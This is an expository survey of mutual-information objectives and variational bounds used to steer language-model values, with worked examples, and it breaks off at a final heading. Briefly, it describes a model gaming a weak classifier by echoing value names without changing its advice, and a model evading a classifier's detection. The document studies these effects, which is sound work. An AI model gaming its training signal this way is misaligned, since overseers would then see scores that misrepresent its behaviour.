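# Mutual information and related measures as objectives for steering the values of language models

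## What it means to steer values by maximising information

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how strongly two uncertain things depend on each other. Researchers use it and several related measures to steer the values of language models. They write a value into the model's prompt alongside the user's question and check whether the answer changes. If the answers are much the same whatever value the prompt contains, the mutual information between value and answer is low. Training can then adjust the model to increase it.

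The set-up has three variables. The query, X, is what the user asks. The value statement, V, is a text describing a value the model should follow, such as a principle or a value's name with its definition, and the designer draws it at random from a list. The response, Y, is the text the model produces. In some methods, V is a constitution, which is a few value statements put into the prompt together. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) uses constitutions in SAMI, a method that fine-tunes a model to raise the information between constitutions and responses.

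### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose a user has written a weak novel and asks the model whether to send it to publishers. The prompt contains one of two value statements, honesty or kindness, each with probability 0.5. For simplicity, assume the model has only two possible responses, a hard truth (the book isn't ready) and a softened answer. It gives the hard truth with probability 0.8 under honesty and 0.3 under kindness.

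How uncertain is the response before anyone looks at the prompt? Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proposed entropy as the measure:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it. It is zero only when the outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum, log n, when all of them are equally likely. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

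The hard truth has a marginal probability of 0.55, which is its probability averaged over the value statements the prompt might contain (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.3). The softened answer has the remaining 0.45. The formula then gives H(Y) = 0.993 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

Now let someone read the value statement first. Under honesty the response has an entropy of 0.722 bits, since an 80/20 split is easier to predict than an even one. Under kindness it has 0.881 bits. The average of the two, 0.802 bits, is the conditional entropy H(Y|V), the uncertainty that remains about the response when one knows the value. Mutual information is the difference:

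I(V;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|V) = 0.993 − 0.802 = 0.19 bits

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Xie points out in *Chain Rules and Inequalities* that a single piece of evidence can leave a court less sure than before, but that on average, knowing one variable never raises uncertainty about another. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

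The measure is also symmetric. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives the equivalent form H(V) − H(V|Y), which here measures how much the response alone reduces a reader's uncertainty about which value was in the prompt. Before seeing the response, the reader has 1 bit of uncertainty. A hard truth raises the reader's probability that the value was honesty from 0.5 to 0.73, and a softened answer lowers it to 0.22. On average 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the response removes the same 0.19 bits.

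The score, H(Y) − H(Y|V), is high when responses vary across the whole list of values but are predictable once the value is fixed. A model that always told the hard truth when prompted with honesty, and never when prompted with kindness, would score the full 1 bit. A model that told the hard truth 95 percent of the time under either value would score zero, because its responses would not depend on the value.

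### Adding the query

Real users ask about more than novels, so methods for language models generally use conditional mutual information, the mutual information between value and response once one knows the query:

I(V;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|V,X)

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information computed separately for each query and then averaged over queries. Xie explains it with a traveller who wants to know whether it will rain. How much the traveller learns from a local's answer may depend on whether they already have a reading from a humidity meter.

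Conditioning on the question can completely change the mutual information between a model's answers and its values. Suppose a cake is dry and a model is asked two yes-or-no questions, "Is it dry?" and "Is it any good?" An honest model answers yes and then no, while a model intent on kindness answers no and then yes. If only the answers are recorded, yes and no are equally common under both values, so the mutual information is zero. Once the question is known, the answer identifies the value, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

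Averaging over queries can also hide an effect. If half the users ask about their novel and the other half ask for the capital of Australia, which has the same answer under honesty and kindness, then I(V;Y|X) falls from 0.19 to about 0.10 bits, even though the model responds to the novelists exactly as before. A low figure can therefore mean either that the model ignores its values or that most of the queries have the same answer whichever value it follows.

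### Pointwise mutual information

Mutual information describes a whole distribution. To score one response under one value, researchers use pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log ratio of a pair's joint probability to the product of its separate probabilities:

PMI(v;y) = log₂ [ p(v,y) / (p(v) p(y)) ] = log₂ [ p(y|v) / p(y) ]

The second form is the handier one for language models. It compares how probable the response is under this value with its marginal probability, and when there is a query, both probabilities take it as given. The example has four pairs:

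| Value | Response | Probability of the pair | Ratio inside the logarithm | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Hard truth | 0.40 | 0.8 / 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Honesty | Softened answer | 0.10 | 0.2 / 0.45 | −1.17 |
| Kindness | Hard truth | 0.15 | 0.3 / 0.55 | −0.87 |
| Kindness | Softened answer | 0.35 | 0.7 / 0.45 | 0.64 |

A positive PMI means that the value makes the response more likely than average, and a negative PMI means that it makes the response less likely. Weighting each PMI by the probability of its pair gives 0.40 × 0.54 − 0.10 × 1.17 − 0.15 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.19 bits, which is again the mutual information. The most negative PMI, −1.17, lowers the total only a little because its pair is the rarest.

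Church and Hanks's *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990) used PMI to find words that tend to occur near each other in newspaper text, and credited the formula to Robert Fano's work of 1961. Fano called it "mutual information", which has caused confusion ever since. In 15 million words of newswire, "doctors" and "nurses" had a PMI of 10.7 bits, meaning they occurred near each other more than 1,600 times as often as chance would predict. Church and Hanks discarded pairs seen five times or fewer, because the ratio becomes unstable when the counts are small. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) averages PMI over whole prompts and responses to measure how much association between the two a language model captures.

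### A ceiling and a zero

Mutual information, H(V) − H(V|Y), cannot exceed H(V), the entropy of the value list, because H(V|Y) is never negative. Conditioning on the query does not raise this limit. The limit is 1 bit for two equally likely values and 3.32 bits for ten. It is lower when the values are not equally likely. If the prompt names honesty nine times out of ten and kindness once, no model can score above 0.47 bits. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the value list, and the 0.19 bits in the example are best read as 19 percent of the maximum.

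Under the condition given in the University of Washington's *Average mutual information*, a model reaches the maximum score when the value is a function of the response, so that a reader could always name the value from the response alone. Good advice that differed clearly from value to value would meet this condition, but so would responses that opened with the value's name, such as "honesty", and then gave the same advice whatever the value. Both would get the same score, although only the first could count as endorsement, where endorsement means that the model acts on the value when it bears on a choice. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem."

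The other consequence is that the objective cannot reward a model for following a value that never varies. If every prompt contains only the honesty statement, V has zero entropy, so the mutual information is zero however truthful the model is. The marginal probability of each response then equals its probability under honesty, so the PMI is log 1 = 0. Designers who want a model to follow a single value must therefore supply something to contrast it with. Fränken and colleagues do this by having a language model write both principles and their antitheses, and they state that their method needs sufficient coverage of such contrasts to work.

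### Where the idea came from, and why it appeals

Linsker proposed in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (1988) that each layer of a neural network should develop so that its output conveys as much information as possible about its input, within the limits of noise and wiring. This principle is now known as infomax. Researchers later trained networks on related objectives in representation learning, where a network learns useful descriptions of images or text from unlabelled data. The value-steering methods borrow from these objectives.

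Maximising mutual information is attractive for language models because their training data already contain the link between principles and behaviour that one wants to strengthen. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has met descriptions of tactful people together with examples of tact. Fränken and colleagues hypothesise that a pretrained model already has a weak statistical connection between principles in natural language and the behaviour that would realise them. They found a small dependence between constitutions and responses in models that had not been fine-tuned. If the connection exists, raising the mutual information should amplify it without anyone showing the model which responses are good.

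Earlier work gave some evidence that information could replace labels. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, wrote 20 prompt templates for each of eight language tasks and picked the template with the highest mutual information between the task's inputs and the model's answers. With the largest version of GPT-3, this method closed 90 percent of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best template's, and it picked the best template on three of the eight tasks. With smaller models it did poorly on two tasks, but almost no template beat chance on those, so there was little to select. These tasks had right answers, though, and Sorensen and colleagues expected their method to work partly because a large model's confidence tends to match its accuracy. It is hard to say what similar relationship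 would support using the method for honesty or kindness.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method in which a pretrained model labels a set of examples, without outside labels, so that each label is easy to predict from all the others. Predictability alone allows degenerate solutions, so the method adds a check for logical consistency to exclude some of them.

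### The usual alternative: human preferences

Most alignment training starts instead from comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes the standard data as a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂ sampled from a model, and a label recording which response a person preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each response y a score r(x,y). It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy in this literature, so that its responses earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

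Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It works on the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l of each comparison, and it trains the policy π to widen this gap, which *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) writes as

Δ = log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(βΔ), where the constant β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. The log ratios resemble PMI, but DPO divides by the reference model's probability for the response, whereas PMI divides by the response's marginal probability over the list of values.

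Both RLHF and DPO need someone to judge a large number of responses. A second language model can do this more cheaply, but this introduces bias wherever its preferences differ from people's. An objective based on mutual information uses only queries, a list of value statements, and the probabilities assigned by the model being steered, so no one has to judge the responses. People still shape the result, since they write the list or choose the model that writes it.

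Unlike a preference label, mutual information doesn't indicate which response is better. If the numbers in the example are swapped, so that the model gives the hard truth with probability 0.3 under honesty and 0.8 under kindness, the mutual information is still 0.19 bits. Maximising it from there could make the model more reliably do the opposite of what each value calls for. The case for these methods therefore depends heavily on pretraining having already linked each value, if only weakly, to the right behaviour. Fränken and colleagues list an initial connection between principles and appropriate behaviour among the requirements of SAMI.

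Preference training also overlaps with information maximisation. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) cites a result that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, DPO can be interpreted as maximising the conditional mutual information between the response and the preference feedback. A person's judgement then plays the role that a written principle plays in SAMI.

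## Variational bounds that turn mutual information into a computable objective

Computing the 0.19 bits in the novel example took only a few lines of arithmetic because the model had two possible responses. A real model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to sum over to compute an entropy. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that exact computation is feasible only when one can carry out the sum over outcomes, or for a few families of known distributions.

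Researchers therefore work with a variational bound, a quantity that they can compute and that provably lies below the mutual information, or provably above it. Most such bounds have an adjustable part, often a neural network, and adjusting it well brings the bound closer to the true value. The proofs mostly rest on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

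D(P‖Q) = Σ P log (P/Q)

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(v,y) and the product p(v)p(y), because the log ratio inside the sum is the PMI for these two distributions.

Most of the formulas below omit the query. To bound the conditional mutual information, one conditions every probability on the query, gives the query to every network as an input, and averages the resulting bound over queries.

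### Guessing the value from the response

Suppose a classifier reads a response and estimates which value statement was in the prompt. If it does well, the response must carry information about the value. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a bound. It starts from H(V) − H(V|Y), written as

I(V;Y) = H(V) + E[log p(v|y)]

where E is an average over value statements and responses as they occur together. The true probability of a value given a response, p(v|y), is usually out of reach, so the classifier's estimate q(v|y) takes its place:

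I(V;Y) ≥ H(V) + E[log q(v|y)]

The two right-hand sides differ by the average of log p(v|y) − log q(v|y). This is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's, averaged over responses, so it cannot be negative. The bound equals the mutual information when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones.

Computing the bound requires knowing H(V). *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is often an obstacle, because the variable may be an image or a sound whose entropy nobody knows. In value steering, the designer chose the list and can work out its entropy, so only the classifier has to be learned.

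In the novel example, the true probability of honesty is 0.73 after a hard truth and 0.22 after a softened answer. A classifier that estimates these probabilities at 0.75 and 0.25 gives a bound of 0.189 bits, close to the true value of 0.191. A classifier that estimates them at 0.9 and 0.1 gives only 0.06 bits, and one that estimates them at 0.99 and 0.01 gives −0.67. All three make the same guesses and are right 75 percent of the time. Overconfidence alone lowers the bound, so one can't judge how tight the bound is from the classifier's accuracy.

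To increase the information, Barber and Agakov alternate between adjusting the system that produces the responses, with the classifier held fixed, and refitting the classifier, with the system held fixed. They also show that raising the bound raises a lower limit on the probability that a receiver reconstructs the source correctly. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this type, with a language model as the classifier, to strengthen the link between a response and each of several values.

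### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

When V is a long text and not a label from a short list, a classifier that assigns it a proper probability can be hard to build. It is easier to score pairs. Let T(v,y) be any function that gives a number to a value statement and a response. An inequality that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983 then gives

I(V;Y) ≥ E_paired[T] − ln E_shuffled[exp(T)]

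The paired average uses each response with the statement that produced it. The shuffled average uses each response with a statement drawn at random.

The proof of the inequality uses T to build a new distribution over pairs, G(v,y) = p(v) p(y) exp(T) / Z. Dividing by Z, the shuffled average of exp(T), makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives T − ln Z = ln [ G / (p(v)p(y)) ], so the right-hand side of the bound is the paired average of that log ratio. The mutual information is the paired average of ln [ p(v,y) / (p(v)p(y)) ]. Subtracting the right-hand side from the mutual information leaves D(p(v,y)‖G), which is never negative. The bound is exact when G is the true joint distribution, which happens when T is the PMI plus any constant.

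Even a crude T can give a bound close to the true mutual information. Let T be 1 when honesty is paired with a hard truth or kindness with a softened answer, and 0 otherwise. T averages 0.75 over the original pairs. After shuffling, half the pairs score 1, so the average of exp(T) is 1.859 and its logarithm is 0.620. The bound is therefore 0.75 − 0.620 = 0.130 nats, compared with a true value of 0.133 nats (0.19 bits).

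Belghazi and colleagues used a neural network for T and called the method MINE, for mutual information neural estimator. It needs only samples, not known probabilities. Each training step draws a batch of pairs, shuffles one side to get mismatched pairs, computes the bound and adjusts the network to raise it. On pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose true mutual information is known, MINE was much more accurate than a standard estimator based on nearest neighbours.

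Estimates computed from a batch tend to be too high. The formula subtracts the logarithm of an average over all shuffled pairs, but a batch contains only a few, and the logarithm of a small-sample average tends to be too low. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's estimates are neither lower nor upper bounds. Belghazi and colleagues noticed a related bias in the gradients and reduced it with a running average over batches. A variant by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan replaces the second term with E_shuffled[exp(T − 1)]. Without the logarithm, a batch estimate is unbiased, so on average it stays below the mutual information, though the bound is looser for the same T.

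### Picking the true statement from K candidates

In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained networks on speech, images and text to recognise the true continuation of a sequence among randomly chosen alternatives. Their loss function, InfoNCE, is now one of the most common ways to maximise mutual information.

Applied to values, it works like a line-up. Take a response and the value statement that produced it, draw K − 1 other statements at random from the same source, and put all K in random order. A scoring function f(v,y), called a critic, rates each candidate against the response. Dividing the exponential of each score by the sum over all K turns the scores into probabilities. The loss L is the average of −ln of the probability given to the true statement, and

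I(V;Y) ≥ ln K − L

The proof reuses the Barber–Agakov bound. Given the candidates but not the response, the true statement is equally likely to be in any position, so the position has entropy ln K. The critic acts as a classifier that guesses the position, and ln K − L is the Barber–Agakov lower bound on the information the response gives about it. The response depends on the position only through the statement in that position, so it gives at most as much information about the position as about the value, which is I(V;Y).

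Van den Oord and colleagues' derivation of the InfoNCE bound used an approximation. Poole and colleagues gave the first complete proof, using a different argument that showed the approximation was unnecessary. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates mutual information between experimental time series, classifies both InfoNCE and MINE as estimators of the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

The line-up bound, ln K − L, also cannot exceed ln K, however strongly the response depends on the value. This is because no probability exceeds 1, so L cannot fall below zero. With two candidates, the bound is at most 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, even if the critic always picks correctly. Each further bit requires twice as many candidates, so certifying 20 bits takes 2^20 of them, or about a million.

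A constitution that takes one of two sides on each of 20 principles has 2^20 possible versions, so it can contain up to 20 bits of information, or about 13.9 nats. Fränken and colleagues train SAMI with two constitutions per query, which limits their objective to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, on any query during training. When Poole and colleagues tested InfoNCE with batches of 64, its estimates levelled off at ln 64, about 4.2 nats, while the true information kept rising. They constructed a family of bounds with a higher limit of ln(K/α), where K is the batch size and α is chosen between 0 and 1, but a smaller α makes the estimates noisier. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a similar logarithmic limit for any method that must guarantee a lower bound from samples alone.

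### What a language model makes computable

MINE and InfoNCE were designed for cases where one has samples and nothing else. A language model offers much more. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

p(y|v,x) = p(y₁|v,x) × p(y₂|y₁,v,x) × p(y₃|y₁,y₂,v,x) × …

To compute the log-probability of a response given the query and the value statement, one feeds all three to the model and sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The only other term needed for the PMI is the marginal probability p(y|x).

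Poole and colleagues show that when the conditional probability is known, its logarithm is already an optimal critic for InfoNCE. There is nothing left to learn, and the bound becomes

I(V;Y|X) ≥ E { ln [ p(y|v,x) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ p(y|vⱼ,x) ) ] }

where the K statements in the sum include v itself. The denominator estimates the marginal by averaging the response's probability over the K statements.

Now suppose the list is finite, with ten equally likely value statements. We can then score every response under all ten instead of drawing candidates at random. The average of those ten probabilities is the marginal probability, so the fraction becomes p(y|v,x) / p(y|x). Its logarithm is the PMI, and the average PMI is the conditional mutual information, so the inequality becomes an equality. The ceiling of ln 10 is not a limitation here, because it equals the entropy of the list, which the mutual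 information can never exceed. If the statements are not equally likely, a weighted average of the probabilities gives the marginal.

Drawing the candidates at random gives a lower figure, even from a short list. In the novel example with K = 2 and both statements drawn independently, half the time the second draw repeats the first, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. As a result, the expression averages 0.096 bits, half the true value. With ten random draws from the same two statements it averages 0.173 bits, and with each statement used once it gives the true value of 0.191.

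When the statements are sampled from a larger set, such as a million possible constitutions, the expression is only a lower bound on the mutual information for the full set. It computes the exact mutual information for the sampled statements, but a random sample usually contains the values in different proportions from the full set. Mutual information is concave in those proportions, so its average over many samples is at most its value for the full set.

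Even with a full list, the average over responses must be estimated from samples because there are too many possible responses to enumerate, so a finite run can give a value slightly above or below the true one. The responses must also come from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities. If the model generates text at temperature zero, always choosing its most likely token, and one then scores that text with the model's ordinary probabilities, the result is not the mutual information for either temperature-zero generation or ordinary sampling.

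### Upper bounds for reducing information

Some methods also need to reduce mutual information, and for this an upper bound is useful. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, want responses that reflect a set of values without copying the example texts that illustrate them, so they reduce the mutual information between the response and those texts.

With p(y|v) in hand, the simplest option is to put any guess q(y) in place of the marginal:

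I(V;Y) ≤ E { log [ p(y|v) / q(y) ] }

The excess is D(p(y)‖q(y)), so a poor guess makes the bound loose. The model's probability for the response when the prompt contains no value statement can be a poor guess. Suppose the model tells the novelist the hard truth 20 percent of the time without a value statement, and 55 percent of the time with either honesty or kindness in the prompt. The choice of value makes no difference, so the mutual information is zero. The formula still gives 0.43 bits, because either value statement makes the model blunter.

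A better guess comes from other value statements. Poole and colleagues take the InfoNCE expression with known probabilities and drop the true statement from the denominator, which turns the lower bound into an upper one. Using both versions encloses the mutual information from two sides without any learned network. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, report that the upper version is numerically unstable when one tries to minimise it, and propose a simpler expression, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

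I_CLUB = E_paired[log p(y|v)] − E_shuffled[log p(y|v)]

The bound takes the average log-probability of responses under their own value statement and subtracts their average log-probability under a random one. Mutual information has the same first term but subtracts the average of log p(y). The gap is therefore the average, over responses, of log p(y) minus the mean of log p(y|v) across values. Since p(y) is the mean of p(y|v), this is the logarithm of a mean minus the mean of the logarithms, which is never negative by Jensen's inequality. The gap is zero only if each response is equally probable under every value, meaning that responses and values are independent.

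In the novel example, CLUB gives 0.40 bits, about twice the true figure. If the model told the hard truth 99 percent of the time under honesty and 1 percent under kindness, CLUB would give 3.25 bits. The true value would be 0.92 bits, and a choice between two values can carry at most 1 bit. CLUB therefore measures strong dependence poorly, but it becomes more accurate as minimisation reduces the dependence.

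When p(y|v) is unknown, Cheng and colleagues train a network to approximate it. The resulting estimate is still an upper bound on the mutual information if the network's joint distribution is closer to the true joint distribution than to the product of the marginals. Otherwise, the estimate may fall below the mutual information, but by less than the network's approximation error, measured as a KL divergence.

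| Bound | What one must know | What one learns | Side of the mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov | Entropy of the value list | A classifier from response to value | Below |
| Donsker–Varadhan (MINE) | Nothing beyond samples | A network that scores pairs | Below in theory, but batch estimates can land on either side |
| InfoNCE | Samples, or p(y\|v) | A critic, or nothing if p(y\|v) is known | Below, and never above ln K |
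| CLUB | p(y\|v) | Nothing, or a network if p(y\|v) is unknown | Above, with no guarantee if a network is used |

### Which way one can safely push

If a lower bound on mutual information reaches 0.5 bits, the mutual information is at least 0.5 bits. Training that raises the bound is safe in the sense that it raises this guaranteed minimum.

Pushing down a lower bound on mutual information does not guarantee that the mutual information is small, because it can be anywhere above the bound. In the two-value example, a classifier that always answers "50/50" gives a Barber–Agakov bound of zero for any model. A model trained to lower the bound can succeed by writing responses that this classifier fails to read but another would read easily. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports this problem with real text, in networks trained so that a classifier could not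 recover demographic attributes from their internal representations. It concludes that the classifier's score during training "cannot be trusted" and must be checked with a separately trained attacker. The training reduced the leakage but sometimes failed to remove it completely.

Minimising a lower bound can still work in practice. Belghazi and colleagues used MINE to limit how much information a representation retained about its input, and reported better results than with established variational methods. But MINE's network has to keep adapting as the system changes, and a low estimate is never proof that the information is gone.

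Upper bounds carry the opposite risk. Minimising one is safe, but maximising one may not increase the mutual information. For example, training the blunt model to maximise the log ratio between its probabilities with and without a value statement would reward any departure from its default behaviour, including one that is identical under every value.

### When a higher bound is only a tighter one

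A lower bound equals the mutual information minus a gap, so it can rise because the information grew or because the gap shrank. In the novel example, changing the classifier's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25 raises the bound from 0.06 to 0.19 bits, although the model hasn't changed. Going from two random candidates to ten also nearly doubles the InfoNCE figure without any change in the model. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), optimising over a class of densities tightens these bounds, which can reach the true value if the class is rich enough.

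When the model and the critic are trained together, a rising bound is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. A fairer comparison uses the same K before and after training and fits a new critic to each version of the model. Even then, the comparison is conclusive only if the new model's lower bound is above an upper bound for the old model. With a fully enumerated list and the model's own probabilities, the bound equals the mutual information, so any rise beyond sampling error is a real increase.

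The gap can also shrink because the model adapts to the critic. Suppose the critic is a classifier that recognises little besides the names of values, and the model's advice already differs clearly between honesty and kindness. The mutual information is high, but the bound is low because the classifier misses the difference. If the model starts putting the word "honesty" into its honest answers, the bound rises sharply, although the advice stays the same and the mutual information barely changes. Echoing means repeating a value's name or wording without changing the advice, decision or action. A weak classifier can therefore reward echoing more than the mutual information itself would.

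It is also doubtful that tighter bounds make better training objectives. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) found that maximising a tighter bound can produce worse representations. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE should not count as a valid estimator of mutual information. Part of the problem is that adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the critic's choice unchanged, so even a perfect critic recovers the PMI only up to a term that depends on the response. Ryu and colleagues add an "anchor" class to the candidates, which makes the density ratio itself recoverable. Their estimates became much more accurate, but the representations did no better on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning benefits from learning structured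 density ratios, not from measuring information accurately. Their experiments did not involve values, but they give little reason to expect that a tighter bound alone will make a model follow its value statements better.

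## Why information is hard to estimate for text

The bounds above describe averages over every response a model could write. A researcher has only a sample of responses, each perhaps hundreds of tokens long, and sometimes can't see the probabilities the model assigned to them. The resulting estimation errors can be larger than the information being estimated.

### How much N samples can certify

McAllester and Stratos prove that N pairs of texts can reliably establish only a limited amount of mutual information, if nothing is assumed about the distribution they came from. If a method gives a correct lower bound with probability 0.99 for every distribution, then on 50 or more samples from any distribution, its bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96.

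The proof relies on the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either text, so a guarantee of high information is also a guarantee of high entropy. Suppose one distribution covers an enormous number of texts, and a second replaces all the rare ones with a much shorter list, whose length is some multiple of N². A sample of N texts from either distribution will probably not contain the same rare text twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. But the second distribution's entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a small constant. A rule that must be right about both distributions therefore cannot guarantee more than that for either.

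Two texts can share too much information to certify from a realistic number of samples. McAllester and Stratos estimated that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits, and certifying that much would take about 10^17 pairs. Their estimate comes without such a guarantee. They trained one language model to predict an article on its own and another to predict it from the related article, then subtracted the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss tends to overestimate the corresponding entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. On shuffled pairs, which share no information, the method gave −2.4 bits, which is impossible for mutual information but a small error compared with 120 bits. On artificial data with a true value of 106 nats, it gave 104, while InfoNCE gave its maximum of 4.85 nats.

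Value steering usually involves much smaller amounts of information. Ten equally likely value statements carry at most 2.3 nats, which is below the limit at any sample size the theorem covers. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has only samples, but a model that reports p(y|v,x) provides more. How much this helps depends on how accurately the researcher can compute the marginal probability p(y|x). With ten statements, the researcher can compute it exactly by averaging p(y|v,x) over them, so only sampling error remains. No PMI can exceed ln 10, so a sample that misses rare responses cannot miss much information, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

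Computing the exact marginal is impractical with a million possible constitutions. McAllester and Stratos show that even someone who knows the joint distribution, but can only sample from the marginals, cannot guarantee more than ln N nats from N samples. They call this setting "arguably awkward", but it fits a language model with a very large set of constitutions quite well. The constitution with 20 two-sided principles would therefore again need about a million samples. The upper bound that uses known probabilities doesn't help much either, since Poole and colleagues found that it has large bias and variance when the batch is too small.

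### Estimates that swing and contradict themselves

MINE and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan variant (NWJ) both average exp(T) over shuffled pairs. With the best possible T, this exponential is enormous for the few pairs that happen to match and close to zero for the rest, so the estimate depends on whether a batch contains any of the matching pairs. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that with this T and n shuffled pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats. MINE has the same problem when n is large. With 64 pairs, the standard deviation of the NWJ estimate is at least 0.37 nats when the true value is 2.3 nats, and at least 18.5 nats when the true value is 10, nearly twice the true value.

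Song and Ermon's remedy, SMILE, clips extreme values of exp(T) before averaging them. On artificial data, this reduced the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with NWJ, with similar bias. However, clipping can push the estimate above the true value, so SMILE is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

An inaccurate estimate could still guide training if it rose and fell with the truth. An estimator that always returned half the true value would do perfectly well. Song and Ermon therefore tested whether estimators respect basic properties of mutual information, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The true information between such images is unknown, but theory still says how the estimates should compare:

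| Property | First variable | Second variable | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | An image | Its top t rows | Zero when t is 0, and never falling as t grows |
| Data processing | Two copies of an image | The top t rows of one copy and the top t − 3 of the other | The same estimate as for a single copy, a ratio of 1 |
| Additivity | Two independent images | The top t rows of each | Twice the estimate for one image, a ratio of 2 |

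No estimator passed all three tests. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE correctly gave zero when no rows were visible, but a generative estimator, which models each distribution separately, did not. InfoNCE and SMILE also did well with the duplicated image. MINE did poorly on the digits, and the generative estimator did poorly on the photographs. With two independent images, the generative estimator came very close to the correct ratio of 2. For the other three, the ratio fell towards 1 as more rows became visible.

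The additivity failure is the most worrying one for constitutions. A ratio of 1 means the second image added nothing to the estimate. If the same happened with two independent principles, a model could get the full score by following only one of them.

Later estimators have had mixed results on these tests. *MMG* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, and reports passing all three on MNIST. *MIST* (2025), which learns to estimate information through supervised training, roughly passes the independence test but fails the other two. The paper calls the reliability of estimators during optimisation an open challenge.

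Text is also difficult because it is discrete, and most neural estimators are built for continuous inputs. Researchers usually convert tokens into vectors, called embeddings, and estimate the information between those. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) introduces INFO-SEDD, an estimator that works on tokens directly. It learns to restore masked tokens in one text and compares its predictions with and without access to the other text. On artificial sequences whose true mutual information was 50, INFO-SEDD gave 47.8, while seven other methods gave between 6 and 33.

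Foresti and colleagues also devised a consistency test for real text. Each machine-written summary had probability ρ of being paired with its source text, and was otherwise paired with a random one. The true mutual information is unknown, but it should grow roughly in proportion to ρ. INFO-SEDD's estimates followed this trend most closely. Two other estimators gave values that rose fairly steadily but were implausibly low, and another failed whenever fewer than half the pairs were genuine.

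These gains are largest when mutual information is higher than a short list of values can produce. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) tests estimators on embeddings of film reviews, in a range closer to that of value steering. With Llama-3 embeddings and a true mutual information of about 2.1, the paper's own estimator gave 2.01, MINE 1.83 and InfoNCE 1.64. With embeddings from BERT, an older model, and a true mutual information of about 1.5, MINE was more accurate, giving 1.42 while the paper's estimator gave 1.22. The best estimator can therefore depend on the embedding.

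Small amounts of mutual information are generally easier to estimate. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports that, with 10,000 samples, InfoNCE's error on one artificial distribution grows from 0.02 when the true value is 1 to 3.93 when it is 10. Abdelaleem (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, concludes that no estimator is accurate in every case, but that neural estimators can be reliable when a few underlying dimensions account for the dependence. A choice among ten values might well affect responses through only a few dimensions, though Abdelaleem's demonstrations with small samples used synthetic data.

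### Small differences add up over a long response

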